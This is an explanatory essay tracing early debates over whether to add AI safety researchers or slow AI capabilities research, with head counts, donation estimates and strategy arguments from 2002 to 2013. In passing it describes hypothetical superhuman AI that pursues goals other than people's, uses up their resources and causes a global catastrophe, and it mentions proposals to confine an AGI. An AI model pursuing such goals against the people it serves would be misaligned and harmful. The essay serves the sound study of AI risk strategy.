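# Adding safety researchers or slowing AI: the neglectedness argument from the early 2010s to 2026

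## What the argument claims

The neglectedness argument for AI safety research is about where one extra person or donation does the most good. It starts from the worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, could cause a catastrophe. In the early 2010s, a handful of people worked on preventing this while thousands worked on making AI more capable. Some of those who worried about the risk concluded that adding one researcher to the small group would do more good than any delay they could cause in the large group's work. They based this conclusion on the problem's neglectedness, meaning how few people or how little money it already had.

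Safety research is work meant to make advanced AI act as intended and not cause a catastrophe. Early writers often called it "Friendly AI" research. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more. A slowdown is any deliberate delay of capabilities research, from one researcher leaving the field to an international halt.

Much of the discussion took place in and around four organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, worked on Friendly AI and argued for its importance. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied threats to humanity's long-term future. The two institutes had overlapping interests. Robin Hanson, an economist affiliated with the Oxford institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, were the opponents in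 *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which MIRI published. GiveWell evaluates charities for donors. 80,000 Hours says in *Can one person make a difference* that it aims to help people do good with their careers.

Around 2012, people who took the risk seriously had two broad ways to act on it. They could fund or do safety research, or they could try to slow capabilities research, for instance by persuading AI scientists to leave the field or by campaigning for limits on it. Few people thought AGI was imminent. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, in a literature survey that MIRI issued as a technical report, noted that many researchers expected AGI within twenty to a hundred years. A donor who sought professional advice would have found little encouragement to fund the research. According to a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, the Singularity Institute was not a strong choice for someone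 who wanted a donation to do good.

### Speeding up and slowing down

The idea that people might choose the order of discoveries, even if they could not prevent them, was already ten years old. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that probably nobody can stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He reasoned that because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, someone would break a ban, and for some technologies, such as self-replicating nanobots, a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom gave the name differential technological development to the policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, for example, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral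 drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

He took slowing technology seriously as an option. In the same paper he imagined that a leading laboratory had just built advanced nanotechnology, that dangerous replicators would soon be easy to make, and that no defence against them existed. In that case, he argued, states should limit the uses of the technology until countermeasures were ready, and should use force against countries that refused to join if persuasion and pressure failed. People who make the neglectedness argument dismiss this kind of option for AI, a slowdown meant to give safety work more time.

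In 2002, however, Bostrom, who introduced the concept, wanted superintelligence sooner. He counted it, meaning an intellect far beyond the human level, among the technologies most worth promoting rather than those to slow down. He argued that it would help against many other threats, including nanotechnology, and that people would have to face its own dangers at some point whatever they did.

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who headed the Singularity Institute, and Anna Salamon argued that a good outcome depended on more than technology. People would also have to solve certain problems in decision theory and value theory before they built the first AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore recommended differential intellectual progress, which they defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress"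 and which includes Bostrom's concept as a special case. For AI, this meant that progress on safety should outpace progress on capability, so that the first superhuman AI people develop is safe. They were thus distinguishing between kinds of AI research, whereas Bostrom had sorted whole technologies into those to speed up and those to slow down. A later post for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, quotes their reasoning alongside Bostrom's.

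Neither definition settles whether to speed up safety research or slow down capabilities research, since either could help safety research outpace capabilities research. The Convergence Analysis post explicitly counts slowing risky developments as differential progress in its broadest sense, though one reader objected that slowing something hardly counts as progress. So a person who fully accepted the 2012 recommendation could have recruited safety researchers or campaigned against capabilities research, and would have needed a further argument to prefer recruiting.

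### The four premises

The further argument has four premises:

1. The more safety research people complete before AGI arrives, the lower the risk of catastrophe.
2. So few people do safety research that one more is a large proportional addition.
3. Capabilities research is so large that any slowdown within reach is a tiny proportional change.
4. Trying to slow capabilities research is costly and may backfire.

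This list is a reconstruction, because the early texts imply parts of the argument without stating them. Writers of the period gave the head count and described a race between safety and capabilities, but the explicit comparison between adding one researcher and slowing AI comes from a later forum thread.

The claim that more safety research lowers the risk supports a slowdown as much as it supports adding researchers, so it cannot settle the choice alone. If what counts is the total amount of safety research done before AGI, people can raise that total by adding researchers or by adding time. Which does more depends on how long a delay would yield as much extra work as one recruit. The premises about the small field and the large one favour the recruit, but only over slowdowns "within reach". Someone who could bring about a long, effective halt would have no reason to accept that comparison.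 For that person, the argument would rest entirely on the claim that slowing has serious drawbacks and may backfire.

The Convergence Analysis post suggests that restricting new technology and open knowledge may provoke more resistance than adding something useful, since people generally like both. Bans on lines of research have a patchy record. A slowdown also delays benefits unrelated to catastrophe. Holding back a technology that is very slightly risky but would greatly improve people's lives would count as differential progress and could still be a bad idea. The author offers these points tentatively and says they need more evidence, but concludes that restricting research should meet a higher standard of proof than, say, increasing the funding of AI safety.

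A different worry is that slowing AI could backfire if only the cautious slowed down. Bostrom illustrated a version of this worry with national laws against a destructive form of nanotechnology. Even if most countries passed and enforced such laws, less scrupulous countries might develop the technology anyway, and it is doubtful that anyone would be safer.

### The average doctor and the next one

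The premises about proportion rest on the difference between average and marginal value. Let B(n) be the total benefit that n people in a field produce. The average value per person is B(n)/n. The marginal value is B(n+1) − B(n), the benefit that the next person adds, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to join. The two values differ when there are diminishing returns, meaning that each additional person adds less than the one before.

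Medicine is an everyday example. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save?*, Greg Lewis, who trained and worked as a doctor in the UK, estimates how much medicine has contributed to health and divides the total by the number of doctors. By this estimate, the average doctor averts about 2,100 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) over a career, where a DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Counting 30 DALYs as one life, that is about 70 lives saved.

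To find the value of the next doctor, Lewis compared countries by their number of doctors and their burden of disease. The burden falls steeply as a country goes from no doctors to about 50 per 100,000 people, then nearly levels off. The UK has 300 per 100,000. On the fitted curve, 100,000 people lose 26,678 DALYs a year with 300 doctors and 26,673 with 301, so one more doctor averts 5 DALYs a year, or 200 over a forty-year career. That is about seven lives, a tenth of the average per doctor.

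Lewis attributes the gap to triage. When he left clinical practice, the remaining doctors took over his most important work and dropped the least important part of their own, so that part was all that patients lost.

The exact ratio is unreliable. Richer countries have more doctors and are healthier for many other reasons, and when Lewis controlled for wealth, education and similar factors, the effect of an additional doctor roughly halved and was not statistically significant. The earlier version, *How many lives does a doctor save?* (Lewis, 2015), gave about 90 lives for the average doctor and about 25 for the next one, a ratio closer to a third than to a tenth. The 25 was a compromise between three estimates of roughly 950, 670 and 645 years of healthy life per career, and a cruder method in the same article gave 120. All four figures are far below the average of about 2,550 years, and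 the example only needs to show that gap.

Marginal values also let people compare very different options. Lewis estimated that he saved about 0.1 lives in his first year as a junior doctor. That same year he gave some £5,000 (about $8,000 at the time) to global health charities, which would save 1.6 lives at $5,000 per life. A donor choosing between safety research and a slowdown has to make the same kind of comparison with far worse data.

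A further correction is needed because a recruit may take a place that someone else would have filled. In the earlier version, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that if ten more qualified people become willing to work as doctors, the UK gains about six doctors.

### From medicine to AI

On this view, safety research in 2012 was like medicine in a country with its first few doctors, and capabilities research was like medicine in the UK. The reasoning about triage and replacement then counts against trying to slow AI by resigning. If one capabilities researcher quits, colleagues can take over the most promising part of the work and the employer can hire a replacement, so the field would slow by less than that person's share of the head count.

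The safety side of the parallel is harder to support. Lewis could fit his curve to data from countries around the world, but nobody had a curve for AI safety. If returns diminish, the first researchers achieve more than the hundredth, but they may still achieve little. A field may be empty because its problem is unimportant, or because nobody can make progress on it.

Bostrom, who complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks, had other explanations for the neglect. The relevant technologies were new and poorly understood, the subject was speculative and crossed many disciplines, and people dislike thinking about depressing things. He also described reducing these risks as a global public good. Those who provide such a good receive only a small part of the benefit, so the world tends to supply too little of it. If he was right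 about the causes, the fact that few people worked in the field was weak evidence against working in it.

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, raised a more damaging doubt about whether the safety work being done at the time lowered the risk at all. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the Institute's claims for the importance of its work were wrong and poorly argued, and that it might even be raising the risk of an AI catastrophe. He also rejected the argument that a small chance of the Institute being right was reason enough to support it. Muehlhauser, who reviewed a draft, told Karnofsky he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky's doubt matters here because adding one person to a tiny group is a large proportional increase whether the group's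 work helps or harms, and if the work makes things worse, the extra person adds to the harm.

Even where the work helps, the value of joining depends on what everyone else does. 80,000 Hours notes that its doctor example assumes the rest of the world stays the same, and that if all would-be doctors in the UK read it and chose other careers, the next doctor could eventually do a lot more good. In AI safety the effect is the opposite, because each person the argument persuades to join reduces how much the next one adds.

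## How many people worked on AI safety, 2000 to 2014

How much another safety researcher adds depends on how many people already do the work. In August 2012, Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, said while answering questions on Reddit that fewer than five people did. Yudkowsky had founded the institute in 2000, and Muehlhauser called it the largest organisation dedicated to making smarter-than-human AI safe.

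Muehlhauser had told one reader that superhuman AI would by default go very badly for people, because it would use up their resources in pursuit of goals other than theirs. Another reader asked whether people shouldn't be "steering away from this kind of entity". Muehlhauser agreed, and said this was why safety research had to outpace capabilities research. He said capabilities research was going at full speed, while there were "fewer than 5 full-time researchers doing serious, technical, 'Friendly AI' research".

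The reader may have meant that nobody should build such an AI at all. Muehlhauser answered with a claim about relative speed and did not say that one more researcher would do more good than a delay.

Elsewhere in the session, a reader wrote that he could not support research into strong AI, another name for AGI. He thought human values were too complex and varied to program, and that the tiniest error could be fatal. Muehlhauser replied "Good", because strong AI research was already outpacing safety research, and quoted the recommendation of differential intellectual progress from his paper with Salamon. He evidently welcomed the reader's refusal to support capabilities research, but did not suggest that the reader persuade others to withhold support too.

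### Whom the count included

Muehlhauser's number is small partly because he counted only full-time, technical work. He told another reader that the most important research was the technical work at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which he contrasted with the philosophical work of most people in "machine ethics", the study of how machines should make moral choices. His count also leaves out everyone who raised money, ran conferences or did advocacy, and would have excluded Muehlhauser himself, who said he spent his days on email and meetings.

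*The AI Problem, with Solutions*, a chapter of his e-book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of the technical problems. An AI that considers rewriting its own decision procedure needs a way to be sure that the change will serve its goals. Existing decision theories had trouble with this because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. If an AI's goals refer to objects in its picture of the world, and it replaces that picture with a better one, the goals may no longer mean anything definite. Researchers also needed a way to derive an AI's goals from what people want, and a way for an AI to act sensibly if philosophers had not yet settled which values were right.

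Few people at the Singularity Institute worked on such problems full time. Karnofsky's (2011) notes from an interview with its staff list four full-time salaried employees, who together earned about $226,000 a year. One was the chief operating officer. Michael Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Salamon was working with Carl Shulman to get the group's ideas into academic publications.

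Two others, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, received room, board and $1,500 a month, and were preparing work for a conference on AGI. The Institute also housed visiting fellows, who worked on modelling friendliness and on decision theory, but also on why people see no sign of other civilisations. The fellows' programme was about to end, and a "Rationality Bootcamp" was to follow it.

On this description, none of the four salaried employees was doing technical Friendly AI research full time, though de Blanc and Rayhawk came closest. "Fewer than five" therefore looks plausible and may even have been too high, although the notes predate Muehlhauser's count by about eighteen months and do not cover Oxford. The notes name eight people at the Institute, not including the fellows, so a count of everyone whose job existed because of concern about AI could easily have reached two or three times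 Muehlhauser's figure.

The notes also complicate the inference that the next member of a small group would be valuable. When GiveWell asked whether the Institute could do a lot more with a lot more money, the staff said they had no immediate plans for more funding. They were spending about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the past year, so they had a small surplus. They did want money in reserve in case they met someone worth hiring. They also thought a project to build a Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, but they first needed the theory and the right team. In early 2011, the Institute lacked suitable people, and a donation would not have produced them automatically.

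Karnofsky went further in his critique of May 2012, writing that most of the Institute's time seemed to go to activities other than developing AI or theory. He also rejected the idea that donors should support an organisation because it was the only one working on a cause they cared about. He advised people determined to reduce existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could make grants later, and to say publicly what it was for, so that potential new organisations could see that money was available. By this reasoning, a donor can accept that hardly anyone works on AI safety and still decline to fund those who do.

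### How large was the AI field?

The most detailed source from the period on the size of the AI field, the other side of the ratio, is a survey for MIRI by Jonah Sinick and a co-author, with data up to 2013. They offered it as a "quick and dirty" starting point. They wanted it partly for forecasting, since progress per researcher-year is more informative than progress per calendar year. They also wanted to know whether a few funders or research groups dominated the field, because those might be the ones to approach about the long-term consequences of AI.

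Sinick and the co-author found very different head counts for AI. The Computational Intelligence Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, had about 7,000 members, the International Neural Network Society had more than 2,000, and the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group had more than 1,000. Microsoft Academic Search, a database of publications, listed 260,000 authors in AI. They cited an official figure of 26,700 computer and information science researchers in the United States. By several of their measures, AI made up about a tenth of computer science, which would mean about 2,700 AI researchers in the country.

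The table divides these counts by five. Since Muehlhauser said fewer than five, each ratio is a minimum for that count.

| Who counts as an AI researcher | Number | For each safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the ACM's AI group | over 1,000 | over 200 |
| Members of the International Neural Network Society | over 2,000 | over 400 |
| A tenth of US computer and information science researchers | about 2,700 | about 530 |
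| Members of the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society | about 7,000 | about 1,400 |
| Authors listed under AI | about 260,000 | about 52,000 |

The highest ratio is the least trustworthy because it defines one group strictly and the other very loosely. Muehlhauser's five included only people doing serious technical work full time, while the 260,000 included anyone listed in the database as an author, even a student with one paper. If fifty people had published something on AI safety by then, comparing authors with authors would give a ratio of about 5,200 to one.

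Another problem with the database was that it listed 11,338 organisations in computer science but 21,802 in AI and closely related subjects. Sinick and the co-author called the high figures for AI organisations a puzzle and gave them little weight. Their estimate of a tenth rests on steadier evidence. AI had 106 of the 1,360 computer science journals, 361 of the 3,519 top conferences and about 10 percent of the publications, or about 20 percent with speech, vision and machine learning included. They also counted six of the 46 Turing Awards, the main prize in computer science, as AI awards, although their footnote lists seven.

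Society membership figures are an unreliable count of AI researchers, because many researchers belonged to no society and some belonged to several. Muehlhauser told Reddit readers that companies such as Google and Facebook were doing much of the most important AI work without sharing it, and that he probably did not know about most of that work.

The ratio is lower when measured in money. In 2011, the US National Science Foundation had $636 million for computer science, of which $169 million went to a division with three programmes. Robust Intelligence was the closest of these to AI. Sinick and the co-author did not have its budget, so they assumed that each programme got a third, or $56 million, which is about 110 times the Singularity Institute's yearly spending of $500,000. But the $56 million leaves out military funders, companies and every other country, while the $500,000 includes board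 for the Institute's fellows and work on rationality. Both errors make the gap look smaller than it was. Leaving out Oxford's spending on AI safety makes it look larger, though probably by much less.

### Who was trying to build AGI?

Most of the people in these counts worked on particular problems rather than trying to build AGI. On Reddit, Muehlhauser gave the examples of speech recognition, translation, driverless cars and software that reads printed text. He said that "many people" also worked on human-like general intelligence, using very different approaches, but he gave no number. The survey does not separate them from the rest of the field.

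If 1 percent of the IEEE society's members had been working directly on AGI, they would have numbered 70, or 14 for each of five safety researchers. The percentage is only an illustration. One person leaving a group of 70 reduces it by 1.4 percent, while one person leaving a field of 7,000 reduces it by about 0.014 percent. Counting only people who work directly on AGI therefore also weakens the premise that any achievable slowdown is tiny.

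Which definition is right depends on how AGI comes about. If a few dedicated projects are likely to build it, only their staff count, and persuading ten of them to stop might seriously delay it. If AGI grows out of ordinary work on speech, vision and learning, then the thousands of people doing that work all contribute, whatever they intend. The argument that capabilities research was too big to slow depended on the second view, which a head count alone could not establish.

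The low end of the range still supports the premise about the small field. One more person among five is an increase of at least 20 percent, whether 70 or 260,000 people worked on capabilities. The size of the capabilities field matters for judging a slowdown and how urgent the safety work is.

### Eight lives for a dollar

Some people tried to express the value of the work in lives saved. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, an annual conference the Institute had helped found, Salamon gave a talk that MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists as "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation". She urged the audience to write down rough estimates and act on them, then made one for AI risk. According to a live report by the journal The New Atlantis (2009), she used about 7 billion lives and a figure of 7 percent, which the reporter guessed was the chance of the world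 ending. She concluded that people should think hard about the benefits and risks, and should fund AI research and the Singularity Institute.

She was quoted in a 2011 fundraising thread on the forum LessWrong as saying "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." She gave the same figure for half a day of someone's time. Eight lives per dollar is about 40,000 times the return at $5,000 per life, the cost Lewis used for global health charities. The number is so large because everyone alive is at stake. Seven percent of seven billion is 490 million people, so even a small part of that, divided by a small budget, is many lives per dollar.

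One reader of the thread replied that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with such a result was probably wrong. Another, Peter Wildeford, wrote that he would spend his money on the Institute if the claim was true. The fundraising appeal quoted Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who had given the Institute $250,000 in the year before Karnofsky's interview. Thiel said the key question was "Where can a small amount make a big difference?" and called the Institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". His reasoning is close to the neglectedness argument, though he was comparing the Institute with other uses of money and did not mention slowing AI.

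In August 2011, GiveWell argued against taking extremely rough estimates of a charity's impact at face value. Donors who do this reason that such an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If a charity is estimated to save eight lives per dollar, they might assume it wastes 75 percent of its money and still expect it to save two lives per dollar, which is thousands of times better than the alternatives.

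Bayesian statistics, which combines an estimate with what one already knows, shows why this can go wrong. Suppose the good done per dollar varies across donations with mean m and standard deviation s, and a new estimate e has a typical error t. If both the good done and the error follow a bell curve, the best guess is (t²m + s²e) / (s² + t²). With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 1,000 with a typical error of 1,000, the best guess is about 1.001. The estimate is unbiased, but it is too rough to change the best guess much.

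A defender of Salamon's method can reply that donations vary in value far more than assumed here. If the standard deviation is 100 instead of 1, the same rough estimate raises the best guess to about 11. The dispute is then about how much better the best donations can be than a typical one, and people who disagree about that will draw different conclusions from the same estimate.

Karnofsky also rejected the appeal to a small chance of success, which he considered a form of "Pascal's Mugging". This is Yudkowsky's name for a puzzle in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth paying for. The Institute's staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that they did not make this argument, although others might make it for them. The Pascal's Mugging objection does not fit Salamon's talk very well either, since 7 percent is not a tiny probability, but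 the objection to rough estimates applies to her more directly.

Karnofsky thought it more than 90 percent likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. If that cut her estimate to a tenth, it would still be 0.8 lives per dollar, some 4,000 times the rate for global health. To reject the estimate, he therefore had to reject the method or doubt that the work helped at all.

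He thought the Institute's work would most likely have no effect. He expected any effect it did have to be harmful, because he believed the Institute was encouraging people to build AI that acts on its own to achieve goals. He thought software that only presents options to its user, as Google Maps does with routes, would be much safer.

### A race, and what to do about it

In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, the chapter he recommended to the Reddit reader who had asked about steering away, Muehlhauser described a race between safety research and capabilities research. He wrote that capabilities research was "pulling ahead" and that humanity would lose if capabilities research won, though he admitted that this was an oversimplification.

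The survey for MIRI gives some support to the claim that capabilities research was pulling ahead. The number of AI publications more than doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, then grew by about half every five years until 2010. Sinick and the co-author had no good figure for the growth in researchers, so they cited, as a very weak substitute, the 3.3 percent annual growth in scientists and engineers in rich countries. At that rate, a field of 7,000 gains about 230 people a year, more than forty times Muehlhauser's total for the safety field, so safety could grow faster in percentage terms and still fall further behind in numbers.

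But in a race, it helps to slow the leader as well as to speed up the one behind. Muehlhauser's chapter considers only one future in which scientific progress stops, a stable global totalitarianism, which he thought unlikely. It recommends two actions that "probably reduce AI risk": donating to organisations that do safety research, such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and convincing others that AI safety matters, especially people who work in AI, have money to give, are young and bright, or hold influential posts. Some of the AI researchers might have left the field once persuaded, but Muehlhauser did not ask them to. The chapter does not recommend slowing capabilities research. The nearest he came was to list, among questions for further study, which technologies people should move funding towards or away from.

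## Why slowing AI was thought out of reach, 2008 to 2013

Before Muehlhauser made his recommendations, Yudkowsky (2008) had given reasons for not trying to slow AI. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he classified strategies for reducing a risk according to how many people must cooperate for them to work.

A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses to take part. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group to act, such as a country's voters or the world's AI researchers. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money for a particular task. According to Yudkowsky, speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing a dangerous one is "a difficult majoritarian strategy", and halting it tends to require "an impossible unanimous strategy".

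Yudkowsky wrote that global political change is not impossible, but that raising a hundred million dollars, though not easy, is vastly easier. That sum was about 200 times what the Singularity Institute spent in a year, so even the easier option was far beyond it. Political change takes decades, luck and a public that is willing to listen. History books mostly cover the few movements that had an effect. He advised people not to bother unless they would devote their whole lives to the cause, and added that one life would not be enough.

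A campaign to persuade AI researchers to slow down would have started from almost nothing. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) reported that he could find no major works on AI as a global risk to cite. He also described a taboo in the field against discussing human-level AI, which he blamed on fifty years of large promises and embarrassing failures. Given that taboo, researchers were unlikely to slow down for fear of human-level AI.

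### What one group could do

Yudkowsky argues that whether a careful majority of researchers is enough depends on how much damage a single badly designed AI could do. If the damage is limited, the majority can make the world safe by building safe systems and copying each other's successes. Laws could help by requiring researchers to report their safety plans or by penalising those whose AIs cause harm. But if one AI could cause a global catastrophe, a few careless researchers could bring one about however careful the rest are.

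Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, so the first AI to pass some threshold might determine the outcome for everyone. In that case, a single group could in principle secure a good outcome by getting Friendly AI right only "in one place and one time", but it would have to succeed on its first try and before anyone else built AI to a lower standard.

Research looks easy under this scheme because the scheme measures difficulty by how much cooperation a strategy needs. The local strategy is very demanding in other respects. Yudkowsky himself called the technical challenge extremely difficult, and the group would also have to finish before a field hundreds of times its size.

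The problem came up in October 2013, when Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed strategy with Karnofsky and two other critics (MIRI 2014). Yudkowsky said civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and he did not expect that to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of going to an AGI project thirty years later with results that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start, though they did not have to be at MIRI.

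One of the critics, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, disagreed. He thought that the more technical safety work people did, the later in development they could add it to a system, and that building safety in from the start would take the least technical work but much more outreach. If he was right, a small group's results could help whoever built AGI, so safety research was a local strategy. If Yudkowsky was right, the group had to build AGI itself or persuade the leading project's developers to work differently. Research would then lose some of its advantage over slowing AI, which is hard because it also requires persuading other developers.

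### Does a delay need a majority?

Yudkowsky argued that it was hopeless to rely on everyone agreeing not to build AI. His argument assumes that one AI can destroy humanity and that no friendly AI can stop people from building more AIs. He compared this situation to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs must turn up eventually. Under these assumptions, a ban that stops most developers does not help if one continues.

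The comparison is an argument against a permanent halt but not against a delay. In a shuffled deck of 52 cards, the ace of clubs turns up after 26.5 cards on average. If people deal one card a year, that takes an average of 26.5 years. If they deal one every two years, the ace still turns up, but after an average of 53 years, so they have twice as long to prepare. The same is true of Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities unless technological development ceases. The conjecture leaves open how long that takes.

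Delaying AI is also less vulnerable than halting it to one group's refusal to take part. Suppose the leading laboratories would build AGI in 20 years and a weaker one in 25. If the leaders stop and the weaker laboratory continues, the halt has failed, but AGI arrives five years later, though perhaps from a less careful builder.

Yudkowsky recognized that speed comes in degrees. He suggested that people ask how much freedom they realistically had to speed up or slow down a technology, instead of whether to develop it. The term "majoritarian" describes a slowdown by law or treaty, which takes effect only with enough support, better than it describes a researcher leaving the field or a funder turning down a grant. Each of these individual choices causes some tiny delay without needing anyone else's agreement.

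A local effort could achieve a tiny delay, but a moderate delay would probably require a majority to cooperate, and a permanent halt would require everyone to. The neglectedness argument depends on how much good each delay would do as well as how hard it is to obtain. Knowing that a permanent halt is impossible doesn't help someone choose between a little research and a little delay.

Two other passages show how strongly Yudkowsky preferred adding helpful work over slowing other work. He considered any technology that increases computing power harmful on balance, because it lets people build AI with less understanding and does nothing to make the AI Friendly, but he did not propose slowing chipmakers. He also considered whether to wait until biologists had made people smarter, so that they could solve the problem better. He replied that anyone who wanted this should speed up intelligence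 enhancement, because it would be hard to convince him to slow down his own research. He argued that if AI turned out to be much harder than enhancement, his research would have done no harm, and if it turned out to be easier, waiting could be fatal.

### AI progress as the problem

Some people did want to slow AI. In *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* (2012), Wei Dai, a software engineer known for his work on cryptography, objected to the phrase "AI risk" because it suggests a small chance of sudden disaster. He thought the phrase let AI researchers assume their work was fine as long as it was unlikely to destroy the Earth soon. He saw the problem as how to build, or become, a superintelligence that shares human values. Since this seemed very hard, he thought AI progress was bad if it brought the deadline closer without helping to solve the problem.

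If each bit of AI progress does a little harm, then even a small delay helps, and advocates don't have to win over a majority before their efforts do some good.

The first commenter to reply asked what a typical AI researcher would do if Dai convinced him, and thought it "absurd" to expect him to quit. The researcher might change topics, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones will advance capabilities. The field also rewards impressive demonstrations, so people who avoid them end up in less prestigious jobs, where they have less influence on the best students.

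Dai answered with five ideas:

- persuade more AI researchers to lend the argument credibility and support projects meant to bring about a good outcome
- persuade the most promising researchers, especially young ones, to choose other careers
- hire the most promising researchers to work in secret
- take the argument to funding agencies and policy makers
- publicise it widely enough that the most promising people never enter AI

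A few people could have started on most of these without anyone's approval. Dai did not estimate how much delay they would bring. He told one commenter that he did not expect to stop AI progress, "but just hope to slow it down some".

Dai had already acted on this. He had turned down offers to co-author academic papers on updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, and had argued against publishing such papers, though he would have liked to see his name and ideas in print. His example also shows that the two kinds of research are hard to separate. Decision theory was part of Friendly AI research, so a paper that Dai held back to slow AI might have been one that a donor to the Singularity Institute wanted to see.

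### Objections in the thread

One commenter put the effectiveness of relinquishment, in which researchers voluntarily give up a technology, at around zero, and thought it would look especially hypocritical for a group planning to build AI to ask others to give it up. This was awkward for the Singularity Institute because the local strategy called for one group to build a Friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one.

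Credibility was a problem too. Another commenter said that the group looked like a doomsday cult to a typical person, and that it should begin by publishing recognised work in AI. Dai agreed that this would help but objected that the publications would themselves advance AI. He preferred to bring better arguments to the mainstream researchers who already took the Institute seriously.

A third commenter asked whether AI progress included statistics, speech recognition or self-driving cars. Dai admitted that he saw no natural place to draw the line and was not sure what to do about it. The argument could even extend to computer hardware, and people in any one area could ask why he was picking on them. This is a serious problem for a law, which has to define what it restricts, but it matters less to a funder who turns down one proposal or a student who chooses another career.

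The participants also argued about how many people it takes to make an advance. One said AI needs a huge team, citing Watson, the IBM program that combined more than a hundred algorithms to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Another replied that Watson had begun with two or three people and that IBM committed resources once it saw the potential.

They were discussing whether a small secret group could succeed, but the answer also affects how much anyone could slow AI by persuading individuals. Suppose 70 people in a field of 7,000 do half of the important work. Each would account for about 0.7 percent of the field's progress, fifty times the average. Dai's focus on "the most promising" researchers makes sense if talent is that unequal. Even so, losing one of them would slow the field by less than 1 percent, and by even less if a colleague soon had the same ideas.

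The thread contains one example of a successful slowdown. A commenter recalled that the US National Security Agency had delayed the commercial use of cryptography "a little" by identifying it as a weapon, and thought someone might try the same with machine intelligence. The commenter did not say how long the delay lasted. If the account is right, a government agency delayed a technology without everyone's agreement, which supports treating slowdowns as a matter of degree. It also suggests that a worried citizen would need a government's help.

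The commenter who had asked what a convinced researcher should do wanted such researchers to have a "line of retreat". More young researchers seemed to be taking the risk seriously, but they could do little except spread the argument or change careers. The commenter hoped they could express their concern in their work, using their existing skills and without ruining their prospects. A capabilities researcher who moves into safety adds one person to safety and removes one from capabilities, so he does not have to choose between adding safety researchers and slowing AI.

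### Regulation, bans and a more stable world

Muehlhauser asked for strategy ideas in a series of posts that began with *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012). His examples of possible interventions were raising awareness, forming a Friendly AI team, differential technological development and studying how to confine an AGI. Slowing AI appears only indirectly. It is one possible part of differential development, and it is implied by a question from participants in a 2011 workshop, who asked how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that people could work on Friendly AI slowly.

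A commenter from the Future of Humanity Institute answered, "Very." They thought that attempts to stop people from building dangerous AIs were unlikely to succeed, but that offering to help companies make their AIs safer could work. In their experience, getting AGI researchers to admit that there might be safety issues at all was more than 90 percent of the difficulty.

Others in the discussion saw a danger in the cooperative approach. If safety researchers gave AGI projects guidelines that seemed to solve the problem but did not, the projects could cite them to anyone who argued against building AGI. Helping companies could then make a slowdown harder to achieve, as well as competing with slowdown efforts for money and time.

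The answers from the Future of Humanity Institute are good evidence of what a well-informed person believed in 2012, but they are brief and give almost no reasons, so they do little to show that the belief was correct. Ten years later, Katja Grace collected and disputed reasons for beliefs like this in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

People had proposed stronger measures, so those who dismissed slowing AI were rejecting an idea they knew about. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) divided the proposals they surveyed into actions by society, external constraints on an AGI, and designs that would make an AGI safe from within. The proposals for society ranged from ignoring the issue to regulating research to banning AGI entirely. In a later version of the survey, they judged that many of the proposals had serious problems or would have little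 effect, but they found promise in others.

### Would slower growth help?

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Yudkowsky himself gave the strongest early reason for wanting more time. He argued that research on safety, or Friendly AI (FAI), is harder to divide among many workers than building an unfriendly AI. He expected safety to depend on mathematics and on insights that build on one another, while people could put together an unfriendly AI from many separate pieces. The builders of an unfriendly AI would probably also gain more from raw computing power.

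In a simple model, a project takes s + w/n years, where s is the number of years taken by steps that must follow one another, w is the work that people can share, in researcher-years, and n is the number of researchers. If capabilities research has s = 5, w = 15,000 and n = 1,000, and safety research has s = 15, w = 50 and n = 10, both take 20 years.

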